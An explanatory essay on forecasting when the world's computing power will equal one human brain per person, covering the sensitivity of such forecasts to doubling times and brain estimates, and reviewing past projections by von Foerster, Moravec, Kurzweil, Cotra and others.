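At any constant doubling time, there is a date on which the world's machines amount to one brain-equivalent for every living person. Forecasters like to quote this date. Putting the world's population, P, in place of N in the formula for dates gives it as

t* = t0 + T × log2(P × B / C0)

The reference case needs 8.7 doublings. The machines match all human brains in late 2043 if capacity doubles every two years, and in early 2033 if it doubles every nine months. The table adds other brain estimates and the 16-month doubling time that would remain once AI uses all the most advanced wafers.

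| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Doublings needed | Date at 9 months | Date at 16 months | Date at 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2.0 | Early 2028 | Early 2029 | Mid-2030 |
| 10^15 | 8.7 | Early 2033 | Early 2038 | Late 2043 |
| 10^17 | 15.3 | End of 2037 | Late 2046 | Early 2057 |
| 10^21 | 28.6 | End of 2047 | Mid-2064 | Late 2083 |

### How errors move the date

If the true value of P × B / C0 is k times what the forecaster assumed, the date moves by T × log2(k). Most of the uncertainties move it very little. Counting every chip sold by mid-2026 roughly doubles C0, which makes the date about one doubling time earlier. Counting only the 40% of peak speed that chips reach in practice delays it by 1.3 doubling times. The United Nations expects about 9.7 billion people in 2050, and using that instead of 8.2 billion delays the date by a quarter of a doubling time, or six months at the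 two-year rate.

Only the brain estimate is uncertain enough to move the date by decades. Raising it from 10^13 to 10^21 adds 26.6 doublings, which take 53 years at the two-year rate and 20 years at the nine-month rate.

An error in the doubling time T changes the wait in proportion. If capacity doubles every two and a half years instead of every two, a wait of 17 years becomes 22, and the 57-year wait for a brain estimate of 10^21 becomes 72. A higher brain estimate therefore makes the projected date both later and more sensitive to the doubling time.

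The method works even if the doubling time changes, because only the number of doublings matters. Suppose capacity doubles every nine months until the start of 2030 and every two years after that. It completes 4.7 doublings by 2030 and the other four take eight years, so the projected date is early 2038. Given the limits on money and factories, this is more plausible than a nine-month doubling time throughout.

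### Similar dates, very different totals

Faster growth has the opposite effect on projected totals, magnifying their errors. By the start of 2050, the reference case reaches 8 brain-equivalents per person if computing power doubles every two years, and more than 6 million if it doubles every nine months. These totals differ by a factor of nearly 800,000, although the crossing dates are only 11 years apart.

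Even small disagreements about the present doubling time change the projection substantially. Josh You gives nine months in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, and Luke Emberson gives seven in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Using seven months instead of nine brings the crossing date forward by a year and a half and multiplies the total for 2050 by about 500. Using ten months instead of nine divides that total by nine.

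The forecast that machines will have passed one brain-equivalent per person by 2050 holds for a wide range of inputs, including all but three of the entries in the table. Estimates of how far they will have passed it depend mostly on the assumed doubling time.

### Shiller's five scenarios

Shiller projects the world's AI computing power under five sets of assumptions rather than a single doubling time. Each set specifies how much more computing each dollar will buy and how much more the world will spend on chips each year. All five start from 1.3×10^22 FLOP/s in 2025. The last column of the table shows his totals divided by the reference brain estimate and then by today's population.

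| Scenario | Gain in computing per dollar | Growth in yearly chip spending | FLOP/s in 2050 | Brain-equivalents per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | None | None | 1.0×10^23 | 0.01 |
| Rather conservative | 4 times | 3 times | 2.0×10^24 | 0.2 |
| Moderate | 16 times | 10 times | 3.3×10^25 | 4 |
| Rather optimistic | 64 times | 25 times | 4.0×10^26 | 48 |
| Highly optimistic | 512 times | 50 times | 3.1×10^27 | 380 |

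The total levels off in every scenario because Shiller assumes that chips wear out and that both chip performance and sales stop growing. Each chip works for five years, and after that a third of the remaining chips wear out each year. With constant sales, the stock settles at about seven years' worth of production. This is why computing power still grows almost eightfold in the first scenario, even though chips never improve and sales never rise.

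In the moderate scenario, chip spending reaches about $1 trillion a year by 2032. In the two optimistic ones, it reaches $2.5 trillion and $5 trillion. Shiller compares the $1 trillion with world spending on passenger cars, and the $2.5 trillion with world spending on information technology. If spending on AI chips keeps growing as fast as it did in 2025, it will pass $1 trillion a year in 2029, earlier than in the moderate scenario.

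The lowest scenario already looks out of date. If the reference stock kept doubling every nine months, it would pass that scenario's 2050 ceiling in early 2028. Shiller calls this scenario extremely conservative and says that none of the five should carry much weight on its own. His figures are also rough. The totals he lists are up to 2.4 times higher than the product of the two growth factors in the same row, and some of his chip ratings are doubled because they count operations on zeros that the chip skips.

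Shiller's three higher scenarios reach one brain-equivalent per person between 2033 and 2035, although their totals for 2050 differ by a factor of almost 100. The reference case would fall between his moderate and rather optimistic scenarios in 2050 if computing power doubled every two years, but about 17,000 times above his highest scenario if it doubled every nine months. Shiller allows that a new kind of hardware, or AI that speeds up chip design, could make even his optimistic figures too low, but either seems unlikely to raise them by a factor of 17,000.

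### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

The best-known failed projection from a growth curve appeared in *Science* in 1960. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students at the University of Illinois predicted that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Ecologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster proposed that people are different because they communicate, so that a larger population cooperates better and keeps more of its members alive. He therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with the number of people. Fitting this to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, gave

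N(t) = 1.79×10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and the population grows without limit. Each doubling takes about half the time left until that date, whereas under exponential growth every doubling takes the same time.

The fit was good, with a typical deviation of 7% over nearly two thousand years. Predictions of the date also seemed to be converging. Von Foerster calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

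| Start of year | Formula, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.2 |

For three decades the actual population was above the forecast curve. Stuart Umpleby, a systems scientist who followed the forecast for years, checked it in 1987 in "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the historian Alan MacEachern dates the start of the formula's decline to about 1993. The two accounts are consistent, since the curve overtook the population at about that time.

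WATTBA's *Doomsday* (2026), an article on a Dutch technology site, notes that the population's percentage growth rate peaked around 1963, three years after the paper appeared. Women began having fewer children, but so many young people were reaching the age of parenthood that the population kept growing. It took 47 years to double to 4 billion in 1974, and another 48 to double to 8 billion in 2022. According to the formula, it should have reached 8 billion in 2003.

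A total can therefore stay on its projected curve for thirty years after the underlying growth has changed. The installed stock of computing power is such a total, and a change in its growth appears earlier in quarterly chip sales.

Von Foerster had considered limits, but he thought technology would keep supplying enough food, as it always had, and he was right about that for the next 66 years. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had left out the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children. Similarly, buyers may stop wanting more chips well before factories become unable to make them or power stations become unable to run them.

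Von Foerster probably did not believe his own date. The fitted value falls in mid-November, but its margin of error is five and a half years either way, and 13 November was his birthday. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through his papers and describes him as a trained magician who never broke character, defending the article in *Science* and then never writing about population again. The complexity researcher Luis Rocha, who discussed the equation with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that he wanted to show how poorly past data predict a system that can regulate itself, and to get people to act.

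### AI Impacts' projection of 2016

AI Impacts used its estimate of the world's computing power in 2015 to chart a projection of the number of brain-equivalents. Most of the lines are based on growth of 25% a year, the top of the range AI Impacts had inferred for 2007 to 2015. A high case uses 86%, the rate Hilbert and López found for application-specific devices. The chart's estimates of the brain's computing power are 3×10^13, 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s.

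At 25% annual growth, the 2015 estimate increases 9.3-fold in ten years, to between 1.9×10^21 and 1.4×10^22 FLOP/s at the end of 2025. At 86%, it reaches between 10^23 and 7×10^23. Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips running by then were equivalent to about 16 million H100s, or 1.6×10^22 FLOP/s, and phones and PCs may add several times 10^21. The actual total was thus somewhat above the default 25% projection and far below the 86% one.

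That makes the default look better than it was, because the kind of arithmetic had changed, and few buyers in 2015 cared about 16-bit speed. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an H100 performs about 6.7×10^13 FLOP/s, so 16 million of them perform about 10^21 FLOP/s, less than the default projection. The low growth rate and the choice of unit affect the comparison in opposite directions.

The starting point was probably also too low. AI Impacts assumed that the cheapest hardware cost $3 per gigaFLOP/s. But Nvidia's GTX 980, a graphics card released at $549 in September 2014, had a peak speed of about 4.6×10^12 FLOP/s, which is 12 cents per gigaFLOP/s. At that price, 10^22 FLOP/s would have cost $400 billion a year over a three-year life. That is within the range of hardware spending AI Impacts assumed, so its reason for rejecting Naik's lower figure no longer holds, and the puzzling slowdown after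 2007 may have been largely a pricing error.

With the most favourable inputs in AI Impacts' projection (a brain estimate of 3×10^13, the larger stock and growth of 86%), the machines would have matched all human brains in 2024. With the least favourable, they would do so in about 2166. At the end of 2025, dividing 1.6×10^22 by 3×10^13 gave about 530 million brain-equivalents, or one for every 15 people. AI Impacts did not predict what the machines would be able to do, and its projection applied only if someone found programs about as efficient as human minds.

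### Moravec's dates

Hans Moravec made his first detailed forecast in *Mind Children* (1988), where he estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Ten years later, in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, he used the retina to raise the estimate to 10^14 and expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

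He was right about the hardware. In 2003 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a machine called System X, which sustained just over 10^13 FLOP/s and cost about $5 million. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, came out in 2022 at $1,599, or about $900 in 1998 money. It performs about 8×10^13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and twice that in 16-bit. His forecast, made 24 years earlier, was accurate to within a factor of two, which is remarkable even though the card's price doesn't include the computer it needs to run.

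Moravec's record on predicting what machines could do is mixed. System X did nothing that resembled thinking, and in 2003 no program could reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph. But he had not promised that the software would arrive at the same time as the hardware. In a 1999 book, he expected robots with human-like reasoning only around 2040.

He also argued that better software would follow better hardware. He wrote that researchers had spent decades using computers with about a millionth of the necessary power, and that progress would speed up once they had more. This prediction has held up well. The neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012 was based on an old idea and ran on two gaming cards, and programs that converse fluently appeared in the decade when he had expected hardware to match the brain.

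Moravec was roughly right about when capable software would arrive, but his calculation left out training. A single gaming graphics card can run a small language model but would need thousands of years to train one of the largest.

### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil used a higher brain estimate and expected faster growth. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he put the brain at 2×10^16 calculations per second and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. He expected the same sum to buy the capacity of the whole human race, which he put at 2×10^26 calculations per second, around 2049.

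In 2023, $1,000 spent on gaming cards bought about 10^14 FLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, so his prediction was too high by a factor of 200, or 7.6 doublings. If performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 to 2.6 years, it should reach the level he predicted for 2023 between 2036 and 2043. His second prediction needs a ten-billion-fold improvement in 26 years, which means performance per dollar would have to double every nine months. Total computing capacity has lately grown that fast, but only with the help of rising spending.

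Kurzweil's forecast for large machines was more accurate. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he expected a supercomputer to reach 2×10^16 calculations per second in about 2010, and the American machine Sequoia reached that speed in 2012. Supercomputer builders can make up for slow progress per dollar by buying more chips, but a person with $1,000 can't.

The same thing may rescue his forecast for all human brains together. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he argued that by the early 2030s the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing, that $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second, and that the new capacity produced each year would therefore be at least

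(10^12 / 10^3) × 10^17 = 10^26

or about the capacity of all living human brains at 10^16 each. In 2025, companies added about 1.3×10^22 FLOP/s of AI capacity. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will reach 10^26 around 2035. Performance per dollar is far behind his schedule and spending is ahead of it, so the two errors partly cancel. They cancel only as long as spending keeps rising by more than 60% a year, however, and AI companies would be spending far more than his trillion dollars by then.

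Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge converses with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a version in 2025, and judges who had five minutes took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has in mind a much longer and harder test, so the question remains open, but most experts in 1999 would have expected even the short version to take far longer to pass. His date for this ability has held up better than his dates for cheap hardware, which counts against the view that the ability followed from the cheap hardware.

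### Cotra's biological anchors and Yudkowsky's objection

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried in 2020 to fix the main defect of these forecasts by estimating the computing needed for training. Her draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, starts with a model that needs around 10^16 FLOP/s to run, ten times Carlsmith's figure. She then describes six ways, which she calls anchors, to estimate how many FLOP training it would take.

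One anchor is the computing a human brain does while growing up, about 10^24 FLOP, which she adjusted upwards because developers are likely to be less efficient than a brain. The other extreme is all the computing done by our ancestors' nervous systems during evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. The estimates in between are based on how the computing needed to train a neural network grows with its size, and they depend on how long the network works before it gets feedback, from a second to months.

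Cotra gave each anchor a weight, and used the price of computing, the willingness to spend and progress in algorithms to project how many FLOP a developer could afford each year. The resulting median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, was about 2050.

Her hardware assumptions have been accurate so far. She assumed that $1 bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, that this amount would double every two and a half years, and that a developer would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025. Together these imply a run of 4×10^26 FLOP in 2025, and Sharma estimates that the largest runs of 2026 use about 3×10^26.

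She was less accurate about software, assuming that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that for language models it had halved about every eight months. After five years at that rate, a given result needs about one forty-fifth of the computing it would need with a halving every two and a half years.

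In August 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Her reasons included that AI able to automate AI research would be transformative enough, and that developers might be able to train it on short tasks such as writing code. She did not base the change on new information about the brain or on any surprise about the supply of chips.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computing so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts, the power the brain uses. In his view, the computing required depends on which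 algorithm people discover, and each discovery changes it by an unknown factor. He also noted that such forecasts tend to put human-level AI about thirty years after the date they are made, as Cotra's did.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were more useful for setting bounds than for picking a year. He argued that if training AI by a known method would become affordable by some date, AI is likely to arrive by then, and a better algorithm can only make it arrive sooner.

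Yudkowsky's argument seems right about the median. The weights Cotra chose for her anchors determined the median, and she changed it by a decade without new biological evidence. His argument is less convincing against Karnofsky's weaker claim about an upper bound. The watts in the example don't set a bound on anything, whereas enough computing does make some inefficient methods possible, including deep learning. But an upper bound also requires a method that works, and it is hard to be sure that the list includes one until someone has built the system.

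A high estimate of the brain's computing power can also lead to a confident forecast in the other direction. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiply the probabilities of ten necessary steps to get a 0.4% chance. They give the lowest probability, 16%, to running such an AI for less than $25 an hour per human equivalent.

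They estimate the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s and allow a wide range for how much an AI would need. An H100 rented for about $2 an hour in 2026. If a human equivalent needs 10^20 FLOP/s, it would take 100,000 H100s and cost about $200,000 an hour. If it needs 10^15, one H100 would be enough, and the cost would already be well under $25 an hour. Depending on the brain estimate, the step is therefore either very unlikely or already achieved.

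If the cost step were certain, the forecast would rise only from 0.4% to 2.5%. If it were also certain that the world could build enough chips and power stations, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 46% chance, the forecast would be about 5%. The rest of the pessimism comes from the other eight steps, which include robots, regulation and war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a small number.

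### How well technology trends predict

These forecasts are a poor sample because they are famous. A fairer test is to apply one simple method to many technologies. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past date, they calculated the average change in cost over the previous five years, extended it forward and compared the result with actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years.

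They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by the average trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate instead of averaging out. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of years used to measure the trend and τ the number of years ahead, then the typical error in the natural logarithm of the forecast is about

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

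The τ term comes from accumulated shocks. The τ²/m term comes from measuring the trend over a limited period, which gives a slightly wrong slope, and it becomes the larger term once the forecast covers a longer period than the data.

Forecast errors for the 53 technologies grew with time much as this formula predicts, once Farmer and Lafond adjusted it for shocks that tend to persist from one year to the next. Trends did break, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. They also found that faster progress is less steady. On average, K is about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. The price of transistors fell by a factor of 1.6 a year with a K of 0.24, while the cost of sequencing DNA fell by a factor of 2.3 a year with a K of 0.83.

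In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues tested several forecasting rules on a very similar collection. Moore's law in its general form, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year, was about as accurate as Wright's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each time total past production doubles. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that progress is forecastable, with the square root of the logarithmic error growing by about 2.5% a year. Over twenty years, that adds an error of less than a factor of two. Farmer and Lafond consider their own model more reliable because Nagy's group treated shocks as temporary.

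Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast when production grows at a steady rate, and past data can hardly distinguish them. Their forecasts for computing would differ if the boom in AI chips ended. Under Moore's law chips would keep improving on schedule, but under Wright's law slower sales would also slow improvement, and both would hold back total capacity.

Farmer and Lafond's formula can roughly estimate the errors to expect in the reference case. The estimate assumes that a forecaster has measured a doubling time of two years over a 20-year period and one of nine months over a five-year period, and that K follows the average relation.

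| Doubling time | Years of data | Typical error in the crossing date | Typical error in the total for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 | 5 years | A factor of 8 |
| 9 months | 5 | 3 years | A factor of 4,000 |

These errors can go in either direction, and they assume a fixed brain estimate of 10^15. The data on AI chip sales cover less than five years, so the second row is generous.

It is generous for other reasons too. Farmer and Lafond tested the cost of single products, but the world's computing power also depends on total spending, which can fall as quickly as it rose. They selected technologies whose costs had fallen over the whole period, which excluded nuclear power because its costs rose. A forecaster in 1970 would not have known to exclude it. None of their forecasts reached beyond 20 years, and 2050 is more than 23 years away.
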